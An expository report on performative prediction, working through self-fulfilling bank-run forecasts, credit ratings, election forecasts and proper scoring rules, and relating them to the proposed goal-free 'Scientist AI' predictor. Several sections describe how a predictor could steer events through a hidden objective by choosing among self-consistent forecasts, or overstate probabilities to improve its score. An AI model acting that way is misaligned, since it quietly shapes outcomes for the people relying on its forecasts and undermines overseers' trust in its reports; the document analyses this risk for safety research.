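# Several self-consistent forecasts: when a predictor's answer changes the event it predicts

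## How an answer can make itself true

A self-fulfilling forecast becomes correct because people hear it and act on it, and a self-defeating forecast becomes wrong for the same reason. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, which fills the road. Economists and sociologists have argued about such effects since the 1920s, mostly about whether a published forecast of social events could ever be right. There may also be several very different forecasts, each of which would be correct if it were the one people heard.

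### A forecast about a bank

Suppose a widely read forecaster publishes a number q, the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run within the month. A high number frightens some depositors into withdrawing their money, and the sight of them queueing frightens others. A low number reassures people who would otherwise have moved their savings to be on the safe side. Write u = q − 0.5 for the distance of the forecast from one half, and let the probability of a run, once the forecast is out, be

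f(q) = 0.5 + 1.35u − 1.8u³.

The coefficients in this example are illustrative and don't come from any bank's records. They give a curve that rises from 0.05 when the forecaster announces 0 to 0.95 when the forecaster announces 1, and is steepest in the middle.

An announced forecast q is correct if announcing it gives the run that same probability, so that f(q) = q. Since q = 0.5 + u, this condition reduces to 0.35u − 1.8u³ = 0. One solution is u = 0, and the others satisfy u² = 0.35/1.8, which gives u ≈ ±0.441. The forecasts that are correct once announced are therefore 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941. Any other forecast is wrong once people read it. For example, the probability of a run becomes 0.244 if the forecast is 0.30 and 0.756 if it is 0.70.

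"Correct" has its ordinary meaning here. If the forecaster announces 0.059 for each of a hundred such banks, and each bank's depositors react only to the forecast for their own bank, about six banks will suffer a run. If the forecaster announces 0.941 for each, about ninety-four will. The forecaster is well calibrated either way, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, even though the higher forecast helps to bring down most of the banks.

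A *predictor* is a person, committee, neural network or other system that answers a question about an event with a probability. A question is *performative* if the released answer affects the event. The question about the bank is performative, unlike a question about the next solar eclipse. The *reaction function*, f in the example, gives the probability the event would have if the answer q were released. A *fixed point*, or self-consistent answer, is a q for which f(q) = q.

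The *baseline* is the probability of the event if the forecaster gives no answer. Suppose it is 0.30 for the bank. The formula for f does not give this figure, because silence is not one of the values of q; depositors who hear no forecast rely on rumour and habit. A forecaster who worked out the baseline perfectly and then published it would be wrong, since announcing 0.30 changes the probability to 0.244. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) treats a refusal to answer as another announcement, with its own reaction. In its example, which has the same structure as the bank, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the reply. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, while the baseline is 0.4.

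The *released answer* is the number that people outside the system see, and it can differ from all of the predictor's internal estimates. In the bank case, a good predictor has one estimate for the case where it releases nothing and another for each number it might release, but the public sees only one number.

A fixed point is *stable* if repeated correction returns the forecast to it after a small disturbance. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.30, notices that the true figure is now 0.244, publishes that, and keeps correcting. The forecasts fall from 0.30 to 0.244, 0.185, 0.131 and on towards 0.059. Both 0.059 and 0.941 are stable. The middle fixed point is unstable, because a forecast of 0.51 produces 0.5135, and further corrections carry it up to 0.941.

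### Setting an answer and observing one

The phrase "if the answer is 0.941" can mean two things. It can mean that a depositor learns the forecaster has released 0.941. This is evidence about the bank, since a competent forecaster who publishes such a figure has probably seen something, such as bad loans. It can also mean that somebody outside the system sets the released answer to 0.941 while the loans, and the forecaster's private opinion of them, stay as they were. In causal inference, the second case is written do(q), and a question about it is an *interventional question*. When the depositor observes 0.941, the probability that the bank made bad loans last year goes up, and so does the probability of a run. Under do(0.941), only the probability of a run goes up, because other depositors still read the number.

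The reaction function belongs to the second case, because f(q) is the probability of a run given do(q). A predictor that confused the two cases would attribute damage done by the loans to the announcement, get the curve wrong and find the wrong fixed points. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction a training requirement. When a query includes do(q), the predictor may revise its probabilities for future events but not for past ones. Heitzig adds that the difference matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. If hypothetical reports come from outside, observing a report and setting it give the same probabilities.

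Answers must also fit with one another. They are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, of which three do most of the work:

- Negation: the probability of a run and the probability of no run add up to 1.
- Addition: if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- Conditional probability: the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

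A *coherence test* checks whether a predictor's answers to related questions obey such laws. The laws relate answers to each other, whereas f relates an answer to the event.

### The dispute over public prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 habilitation thesis that economic theory and statistics could not forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument, any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. Morgenstern thought that all predictions about social life had this problem and that predictions about nature did not. In the terms of the bank example, he saw that f is not constant, but he was wrong to infer from this that no published q could satisfy f(q) = q.

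In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of analytical sociology, Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, but he illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932 the flourishing Last National Bank fails because its depositors come to believe that it will. Merton's prophecy starts out false, but in the case of the bank with a published forecast, a forecaster who knows f and announces 0.941 believes nothing false at any point. Although the figure is far from the baseline, it accurately states what will happen now that it is public. Karl Popper's term "Oedipus effect", from 1957, is broader because it also covers predictions that prevent what they predict.

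Two replies to the pessimists appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished public predictions from private ones, which nobody hears and which therefore cannot influence anything, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. In their example of a commodity market, suppliers base their price expectations partly on the published forecast P, and those expectations affect the actual price p, so p = R(P), with R in the role of f. Herbert Simon treated election forecasts in the same way. Voters may flock to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect), and either response changes the vote. Both papers showed that some forecast equals the outcome it produces if the reaction has no sudden jumps and stays within bounds. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties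 of social prediction are those of private prediction, so a forecaster who understands the system well enough to be right in private can also be right in public.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster must know R to find a correct public forecast, and that R depends on how far the public believes the forecast. If half the depositors stop reading the newspaper, the curve changes and the fixed points move with it. A correct public forecast might therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

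Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers who avoid the road they think will be busy are hermits, and a bank run is his example of an event in which everybody is a tracker. Among trackers, expectations sustain themselves, so a fully believed public prediction can be correct even where no correct private prediction was available. The forecaster's main obstacle is then credibility. For an event like a bank run, there may be several numbers that would each prove correct if published, and a trusted forecaster's announcement determines which of them does. The forecaster therefore does not have to search for a single correct number, which is far from Morgenstern's position. This point received little attention in the debate. Heitzig observes that the work descending from 1954 considers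 only a single number, whether it exists and how to find it.

### A predictor meant to have no goals

The remaining question, which number to announce when several would be correct, has become practical because of a proposal in AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals. The research organisation LawZero is now trying to build it. Its central component is a predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. Training pushes that probability towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a prior and a fixed body of data jointly imply. Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out. Contextualisation rewrites most text as a record that some source made a claim. For example, "the Sun revolves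 around the Earth" becomes a fact about what Ptolemy wrote, and the predictor has to infer separately whether the claim is true. Consequence invariance forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers after their release.

The predictor is surrounded by a *scaffold*, ordinary code that people can inspect, and any agency the system needs belongs there. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives a goal, draws up a plan and proposes to deploy a software patch, while the predictor only estimates. The scaffold also decides what the public sees. It can release an estimate, withhold it, or put it through a guardrail first. For the guardrail, the predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with abstaining. If the increase exceeds a fixed threshold, the scaffold outputs a symbol that means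 "no prediction". The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore uses separate symbols for the trained predictor and the released answers, and it leaves any choice among several fixed points to the scaffold, under explicit and audited criteria. Much of the design has yet to be implemented, and the paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm.

Performative questions remain a problem even with consequence invariance. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that an estimator that ignores the influence of its own answers will make systematic errors, while one that accounts for this influence may have an incentive to pick outputs that make its estimates come true. In the bank example, the first kind of predictor would publish 0.30 and be wrong. The second kind could find all three fixed points, but something would still have to determine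 which one it publishes.

Bengio and colleagues raised this worry in 2025. They wrote that even a system that tries to be correct might face several predictions that would each be correct if made, and could then in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. They presented this as a hypothetical scenario and reported no observed case. They also considered it critical that the system have only one valid probability for each query, because several equally correct answers could let a hidden process steer events. However, the failure of uniqueness they analyse there comes from questions whose premises have probability zero, which leaves the conditional probability undefined. Asking consistent questions prevents that failure, but the question about the bank is already consistent. Even if the predictor has exactly one estimate for each do(q), there are still three numbers that would each be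 correct if published.

A *selection rule* determines which fixed point the predictor reports. It may be a line of code in the scaffold or a learned tendency of a trained network that nobody wrote down. In the second case, it could reflect a *hidden objective*, a preference over outcomes that shapes a system's answers and that its designers did not specify. Such a preference could affect outcomes even if every forecast were calibrated. Over the hundred banks, the choice between 0.059 and 0.941 changes the expected number of runs by about eighty-eight.

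## How many self-consistent answers a question has

The question about the bank has three correct forecasts, but other questions have one, none or infinitely many. The number depends on the shape of the reaction function f, above all on how steeply it rises.

### Why there is usually at least one

Suppose f is continuous, so that a small change in the released answer never makes the probability of the event jump. Let g(q) = f(q) − q, the amount by which the event's probability exceeds the forecast. Because f(q) is always between 0 and 1, g(0) = f(0) is at least zero and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most zero. Since g is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(q) = 0 for at least one q between 0 and 1. At that q, f(q) = q, so the forecast is a fixed point.

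Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this proof, which goes back to Simon's 1954 paper, as a drawing exercise. Someone draws a square and its rising diagonal, then draws a line from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to meet the diagonal, and each point where they meet represents a forecast that comes true.

This argument works for a single number. If the question is which of three candidates will win, a forecast consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible forecasts fill a triangle instead of a line. There is then no single quantity whose change of sign would reveal a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map of the triangle into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The same holds for any finite number of outcomes, and for a batch of yes-or-no questions that a forecaster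 answers together, even if the answer to one affects the events in the others. The theorem does not give the number of fixed points or a way to find them.

### What the slope determines

If f never rises as q rises, there is exactly one fixed point, because g then always falls as q rises and can reach zero only once. Forecasts of heavy traffic fit this case because they keep drivers away.

Even a unique answer may be hard to reach. Suppose the event is a traffic jam and the curve is the mirror image of the bank's, f(q) = 0.5 − 1.35u + 1.8u³, with u = q − 0.5 as before. The only correct forecast is 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.51 and keeps replacing the forecast with the probability it produces gets 0.487, then 0.518. The swings widen until the forecasts alternate between 0.059 and 0.941. Both are badly wrong, because announcing either one makes the probability of a jam equal to the other.

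If f rises, there may be more than one answer, but the number of answers is normally odd. Suppose that f(0) is above 0, that f(1) is below 1, and that the curve passes from one side of the diagonal to the other each time they meet. The curve then starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Since each crossing switches the side the curve is on, the number of crossings must be odd.

An even number of correct forecasts requires a coincidence, such as a curve that touches the diagonal and turns back. Suppose bad news about the bank's loans adds 0.05 to the probability of a run at every value of the forecast, up to a ceiling of 1. The correct forecasts are now 0.167, 0.333 and 1. If the news adds 0.06 instead, the only correct forecast is 1. As the addition grows, the two lower forecasts move towards each other, merge at 0.245 when the addition is about 0.0594, and then disappear. There are two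 correct forecasts only at the point where they merge. A forecaster who publishes the lowest correct figure would have to go from 0.167 to 1 because the underlying risk had risen by one percentage point.

Suppose a and b are both fixed points of f, with b the larger. Then f(b) − f(a) = b − a, so the average slope of f between them is exactly 1. If f is smooth, either its slope exceeds 1 somewhere between a and b, or its slope is 1 throughout and every forecast q between them satisfies f(q) = q. So if the correct answers are separate points rather than a continuous range, there must be a range of forecasts between them in which raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the probability of the event by more than one point.

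For the bank, the slope of f is 1.35 − 5.4u², which is 0.30 at the fixed points 0.059 and 0.941, and 1.35 at 0.5. Each correction multiplies a small error by 0.30 near 0.059 or 0.941, and by 1.35 near 0.5. In general, a fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if it is above 1 or below −1. The slope of the bank's curve is above 1 only for forecasts between 0.245 and 0.755.

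A question can have several separate answers only if the curve has a slope above 1 somewhere, but such a slope doesn't guarantee them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody notices the forecast, in which case the baseline of 0.30 applies. The probability of a run is then 0.06 + 0.8f(q). This curve has a maximum slope of 1.08 but only one fixed point, at about 0.137. If the chance of going unnoticed is above 26%, the slope never reaches 1, so there can't be a second answer.

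By contrast, if the slope at a fixed point is above 1, there is at least one more fixed point on each side of it. Just to the right, the curve is above the diagonal, and it has to come back down to the diagonal by q = 1. Just to the left, the curve is below the diagonal, but it was on or above the diagonal at q = 0, so it must meet the diagonal on that side too.

### The general uniqueness condition

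Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved a uniqueness theorem for trained models in the paper that founded the field of performative prediction. They considered a model with parameters θ whose use changes the data it will later face. Their condition involves three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move. If the parameters change by a distance d, the distribution of the data changes by at most εd. They measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other.
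- γ measures how strongly the loss, the penalty for errors, curves upwards around its minimum.
- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one model that is optimal for the data its own use produces, and repeated retraining converges to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", which in this report's terms means that it is a fixed point, whether or not small disturbances die out.

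For a single yes-or-no question, the parameter is the forecast q and the outcome y is 1 or 0. If the loss is the squared error (y − q)², its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − y). This derivative changes by 2 for each unit change in q or y, so β = 2. The curvature γ is also 2, so γ/β = 1. The earth mover's distance between two yes-or-no distributions is the difference between their probabilities of "yes", so ε is the largest absolute slope of f. The theorem therefore requires ε to be less than 1. In the bank example ε is 1.35, so the condition fails.

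The traffic example also fails this condition, with a slope of −1.35, although it has only one fixed point. The condition excludes steep falls as well as steep rises because it guarantees that retraining converges, and retraining does not converge in the traffic example. Only steep rises can produce more than one fixed point.

Failing the condition doesn't prove that there are several answers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats a violated assumption as the loss of a guarantee. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the outcome always lands at εθ, and there is a single performatively stable point for every value of ε except γ/β, including much larger values. In that example, however, the reaction is a straight line and the outcome can be any number. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't follow a line steeper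 than 1 across the whole range of forecasts. It has to flatten towards the ends, and if the steep part meets the diagonal, the flattening creates extra crossings.

Proving that a performatively stable model exists takes much weaker assumptions than proving that there is only one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that one exists for any finite ε, provided that the set of possible parameters is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous and convex.

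Influence below the threshold still changes the correct answer. In an example from the same paper, the forecast affects the bias of a coin. Suppose the coin would land heads with probability 0.6 if the forecaster announced 0.5, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that probability by 0.3 percentage points. A forecaster who accounts for the feedback then has only one self-consistent answer, 0.5 + 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.643.

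### Jumps, and a case where every answer is correct

If f is not continuous, there may be no correct answer. Suppose a supervisor guarantees all deposits as soon as the published probability of a run reaches 0.5. Let f(q) be 0.9 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.1 from 0.5 on. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.4, and any forecast from 0.5 upwards is too high by at least 0.4. The least wrong forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.4. To show that a performatively stable point need not exist, Perdomo and colleagues use a more extreme case in which the outcome is certain to be 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and certain to be 0 otherwise.

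A less abrupt policy restores a correct answer. Suppose the supervisor's probability of intervening rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.45 to 0.55. Then f falls continuously from 0.9 to 0.1 over that range, and f(0.5) = 0.5. The slope there is −8, so a forecaster who repeatedly corrected the forecast would not settle on 0.5.

An upward jump can instead remove the unstable fixed point between two stable ones, which leaves an even total. If f(q) is 0.1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.9 from 0.5 on, then 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct, but no number between them is, because the curve jumps from below the diagonal to above it without meeting it. A reaction function that never falls always has at least one fixed point, however many jumps it has. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Heitzig describes as replacing Brouwer's requirement of continuity with one of monotonicity.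 He applies it to answers that are sets of probabilities. A question can therefore lack a self-consistent answer only if a higher forecast can make the event less likely. A question about an event like a bank run always has at least one, because more alarm only makes the run more likely.

The remaining possibility is a slope of exactly 1 throughout. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described such a case, "Leap", in 2013. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his credence that he will. The "answer" here is Bob's own credence and not a published forecast, but the structure is the same, with f(q) = q. Every credence from 0 to 1 is correct, including certainty that he will fall and certainty that he will make it. If something lowers his credence from 0.8 to 0.7, his chance of success also falls to 0.7, so nothing pushes his credence back towards 0.8 or further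 away from it.

Leap depends on an exact match between confidence and chance. If Bob's chance at credence x were 0.05 + 0.9x, the only correct credence would be 0.5. Real questions are unlikely to have a continuum of correct answers, but if the curve runs close to the diagonal over a wide range, any forecast in that range would be nearly correct. It would take many observations to show that one was slightly off.

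### Many questions at once

The number of self-consistent answers grows quickly if a predictor handles many performative questions. Suppose there are m banks like the one in the example, and each bank's depositors react only to the forecast for their own bank. A list of m forecasts, one per bank, is self-consistent if every forecast on it is. Each bank has three self-consistent forecasts, so there are 3^m self-consistent lists. Two of the three forecasts are stable, and a list is stable only if all its forecasts are, so 2^m lists are stable. For ten banks, there are 59,049 self-consistent lists, of which 1,024 are stable. For a hundred banks, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ stable lists.

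All these lists are calibrated, as are the lists that give every bank the same correct figure. By mixing low and high figures, the forecaster can set the expected number of runs almost anywhere between 6 and 94 out of a hundred, and can also choose which banks are likely to have one.

The growth depends on the banks being separate. If depositors everywhere react only to the average of all the forecasts, every bank has the same probability of a run. A self-consistent list must then give every bank the same number, and that number must satisfy the original equation, so there are three self-consistent lists however many banks there are. A predictor that gives millions of people answers about their own affairs is closer to the case of separate banks than a central bank that publishes one forecast for the economy is.

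### Whether real influence is strong enough

So far the steep curve has been an assumption. To count as evidence for several fixed points, a study has to indicate that the slope is above 1 somewhere, which is a much stronger finding than that forecasts affect behaviour. If f never falls, f(q) lies between f(0) and f(1) for every q, so every fixed point does too, and the correct answers can be at most f(1) − f(0) apart. Economic models of banks and credit ratings easily produce several widely separated fixed points, while the experimental evidence mostly shows only that forecasts influence behaviour.

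*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard model of a bank run. Each depositor puts one unit of money into a bank, which invests it in a project that pays well after two periods but returns only the original stake if the bank stops it after one. Some depositors discover they need their money early, and the others can wait. The bank promises early withdrawers a little more than they put in, serves them in order of arrival until the money is gone, and divides whatever remains among those who waited.

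This gives two outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the project doubles the money, the bank promises early withdrawers 1.25 per unit deposited, and 25% of depositors need their money early. If only that 25% withdraw, those who wait receive 1.83 each, so anyone who can wait does better by waiting. If everybody tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only the first 80% of the queue and anybody who waits gets nothing, so joining the queue is better. The better choice switches from waiting to withdrawing when 60% of deposits leave early, because a patient depositor then gets 1.25 either way.

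Suppose a trusted forecaster announces what share of deposits will be withdrawn early. If the announced figure is below 60%, the patient depositors stay and the true share is 25%. If it is above 60%, everybody runs and the true share is 100%. Forecasts of 25% and 100% would therefore both come true. A third answer, 60%, is unstable and correct only if the right number of indifferent depositors happen to withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig exclude it as "not economically meaningful", whereas Narayanan (2026) counts three equilibria in *Lecture 3*, teaching notes on the model.

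This is a clear but theoretical case of several fixed points. The curve is so steep because all patient depositors have the same information and the same tipping point, an assumption economists have questioned. Narayanan's notes present a 2005 model by Goldstein and Pauzner as resolving the multiplicity. In that model, each depositor has slightly different private information about the bank's investments, and only one equilibrium remains. A forecast that everybody reads works against this result because it gives depositors common information to act on. Deposit insurance is a more practical obstacle to having several answers. If the government guarantees the money, patient depositors have no reason to run whatever the forecast, and the upper answer disappears.

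Credit ratings are closer to a predictor's forecasts, because a rating is a published estimate of the probability of default. Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2011 draft, published 2013) models a firm whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. The shareholders decide when to stop paying, and the rating agency aims only to match the true probability of default. A low rating can be accurate because it makes the debt more expensive, so the shareholders stop paying earlier. A high rating can also be accurate, because lower interest payments lead them to keep paying for longer. Manso calls the equilibrium with the lowest ratings "tough" and the one with the highest ratings "soft". In his base-case calculation, bankruptcy costs have a present value of about 10% of the firm's assets in the tough equilibrium and almost nothing in the soft one, although the agency is accurate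 in both.

Accuracy doesn't settle which rating the agency gives, but other features of its situation can. Manso argues that a small fee from the rated firm would give the agency an interest in the firm's survival and so favour the soft equilibrium. A stress test that asks whether the firm would survive a downgrade could favour the tough one. If several agencies compete and interest payments depend on the lowest of their ratings, only the equilibrium with the highest probability of default remains. Manso also finds that a unique equilibrium is always stable, but that when there are several, a small shock to the firm's finances can cause immediate default or a downgrade of many notches at once. The bank example showed the same kind of sudden move when one extra percentage point of risk removed the two lower answers.

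Manso's several equilibria also come from a model, but the feedback it assumes has empirical support. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having financial contracts with clauses triggered by their rating. Manso also cites a natural experiment from April 1982, when Moody's divided its rating classes more finely, so that an A-rated firm became A1, A2 or A3. Bond yields moved in the direction of the new labels. Since the change in labels came from Moody's and not from the firms, this shows that ratings influence yields, but it doesn't show that the slope is above 1.

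In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu compared laboratory markets with and without a rating agency and found that ratings strongly affected where investors put their money. When there was feedback, ratings did this mainly by changing investors' beliefs about what other investors would do, rather than their beliefs about the firms. Inflated ratings helped investors coordinate and mostly improved results. Beliefs about other people also explain why the curve is so steep in the bank-run model, so this effect is more relevant to whether a question has several answers than an effect through beliefs about the firms would be. However, a strong response to ratings doesn't show how many different ratings would prove accurate.

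Elections have been part of the subject since Simon's analysis of bandwagon and underdog effects, and a rough calculation shows how strong a bandwagon effect must be to produce more than one correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability q that candidate A will beat candidate B, and moving q from 0 to 1 would add k percentage points to A's lead. Suppose also that the candidates would be level at a forecast of 0.5, and that the remaining uncertainty about the lead is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The slope of f at 0.5 is then about 0.4k/s. If the forecast can move the lead by two points and s is four points, the slope is 0.2 and there is one correct forecast. If s is only half a point, the slope is 1.6 and the correct forecasts are about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. An underdog effect makes k negative, and there is then only one correct forecast, however strong the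 effect is.

An experiment showing that forecasts affect turnout would therefore not be enough to show that a question has several correct answers. The bandwagon effect would also have to be large compared with the uncertainty about the result, and polls usually leave an uncertainty of several points. That uncertainty, s, depends on how much the forecaster knows, so a better-informed predictor faces a steeper curve in a close race. If it knew everything except the effect of its own forecast, it would have two stable correct answers whenever the lead at a forecast of 0.5 was smaller than k/2 in either direction, which for k = 2 means races within one point. In all other races, better information would flatten the curve and leave a single answer.

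The most recent experiments concern how people react to AI predictions about themselves. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1, and box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant may take both boxes or only box B. An AI has supposedly predicted the choice beforehand and put $3 in box B only if it predicted that the participant would take only box B. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking only box B.

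In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 45% and 42% in two versions with an AI, and 15.3% in both versions with a random device. Over the two studies, an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. A third study used hypothetical stories about job interviews, mobile data plans and freelance work. Participants made the equivalent choice 26.7% of the time with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no predictor.

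These results show that some people change their behaviour because they believe a machine has predicted it. They give no information about the slope of f, which describes what happens when the content of the prediction varies. Participants didn't see the prediction before choosing, and the only difference between conditions was whether there was a predictor.

The fourth study comes closer. Its 201 participants made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of them the AI always predicted that they would take only box B, and for the others it always predicted both boxes. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

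With two groups of nearly equal size, an accuracy of 59.2% means that the share of people who took only box B differed by about 18 percentage points between the groups. In the last round, that share was 30.6% among people for whom the AI always predicted "both", so it was roughly 49% among the others. If we treat the two policies as forecasts of 0 and 1 and join the results with a straight line, the slope is about 0.18 and the only self-consistent forecast is about 0.375. The study didn't test forecasts in between, where the curve could be steeper. But if the curve never falls, every self-consistent forecast lies between 0.31 and 0.49, so even if there are several, they are close together.

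Part of the 18 points may also come from participants learning from their losses. When the AI always predicted "both", box B was always empty, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing in that round. Participants could learn to take the sure dollar without believing that the AI knew what they would do.

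## Which answer scoring and training favour

Human and artificial forecasters usually learn from a score. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the event. The usual example is the Brier loss, the squared error (y − q)² between the outcome y and the forecast q. When the forecast does affect the event, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the correct one.

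Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score after accounting for how each possible forecast would affect the event. The performatively stable forecasts are the fixed points if the scoring rule is *strictly proper*, meaning that only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The optimal forecast is usually not a fixed point.

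### The bank under the Brier loss

The expected Brier loss of announcing q is

L(q) = (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The second is the loss that even a correct forecast incurs because the event is uncertain. It is largest when the probability is one half and zero when the probability is 0 or 1. A forecaster of eclipses can reduce only the first term, but a forecaster who influences depositors can also reduce the second by making the outcome more predictable.

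For the bank's curve, with u = q − 0.5, the loss works out as 0.25 − 1.7u² + 3.6u⁴. It is lowest where u² = 1.7/7.2, which gives q = 0.986 or q = 0.014. Low forecasts mirror the high ones shown here:

| Released answer | Probability of a run | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.941 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |
| 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.0013 | 0.0480 | 0.0493 |
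| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

The two outer fixed points each receive a penalty of 0.0556, and the middle one receives 0.25. The lowest penalty goes to a slightly false answer that overstates the probability of a run by 3.6 percentage points. Even a forecast that the bank will certainly fail receives a lower penalty than the correct forecast of 0.941.

Small errors add very little to the loss, because the loss from error grows with the square of the error. Raising the forecast from 0.941 to 0.951 adds about 0.00005 in this way, but it also makes a run slightly more likely and so more predictable, which lowers the loss by about 0.0024.

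Among fixed points, the Brier loss favours those furthest from one half. In Heitzig's startup example, the correct forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09, and 0.8 has a loss of 0.16. More generally, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under any strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no question, the fixed point with the best score is either the lowest or the highest.

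Which of the two correct forecasts scores higher depends on the scoring rule, and even a strictly proper rule can favour the one that makes a bank run likely. Suppose the forecaster receives the negative of the Brier loss, plus a bonus of one point if a run occurs. This rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster who can't influence the bank can't affect the bonus. But if depositors react to the forecast, the correct forecast of 0.941 has an expected score of 0.885, while the correct forecast of 0.059 has an expected score of only 0.003.

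Even when two fixed points have the same loss, the best reports near them may have different losses. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the outer two tie with a Brier loss of 0.09. But the probability of a run rises more steeply with the report around 0.9 than around 0.1, so exaggerating reduces the loss more near 0.9. The best report on the low side is about 0.03, with a loss of 0.078. The best report overall is 1, with a loss of 0.054, although the probability of a run is then 0.946.

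### Why the best report is almost never correct

The same thing happens under other scoring rules and when there is only one correct answer. Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecast q that is correct. A rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G, one whose graph curves upwards. If g is the slope of G, the expected score of announcing q is G(q) + g(q)(f(q) − q). Setting the derivative of this to zero gives the error of an optimal report that lies strictly between 0 and 1:

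q − f(q) = f′(q) × g(q)/g′(q).

For the Brier loss, g(q)/g′(q) is q − 0.5, so the error is the slope of the reaction function times the distance of the report from one half. For the bank at 0.986, the error is 0.075 × 0.486, or 0.036.

The error is zero only if, by coincidence, the forecast has no influence at that point or g is zero there. For the Brier loss, g is zero only at a report of exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point.

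They also showed that the problem remains when influence is weak. For every strictly proper rule and every p* strictly between 0 and 1, they constructed a reaction function with slope below 1 whose only fixed point is p*, but under which another report scores better than p*. They start from the curve f(q) = q, on which every forecast is correct, as in Greaves's Leap. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ scores better than p* on this curve. Bending the curve very slightly towards p* makes p* the only fixed point, but lowers the score of p′ so little that it still scores better than p*.

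The coin from the previous section has a slope of 0.3 and a single self-consistent forecast of 0.643. Under the Brier loss, the best report is 0.75, which makes the true probability 0.675. So even when there is only one self-consistent forecast, a forecaster who maximises the score will still overstate the probability, in this case by 7.5 percentage points.

### How large the errors are

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, the error can't exceed half the steepest slope of f, so a slope of 0.2 allows an error of up to ten percentage points. For the logarithmic score, whose negative is the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope. The bank's best report under that score is 0.966, at which the true probability is 0.947. The logarithmic score limits the exaggeration because it heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn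 out wrong.

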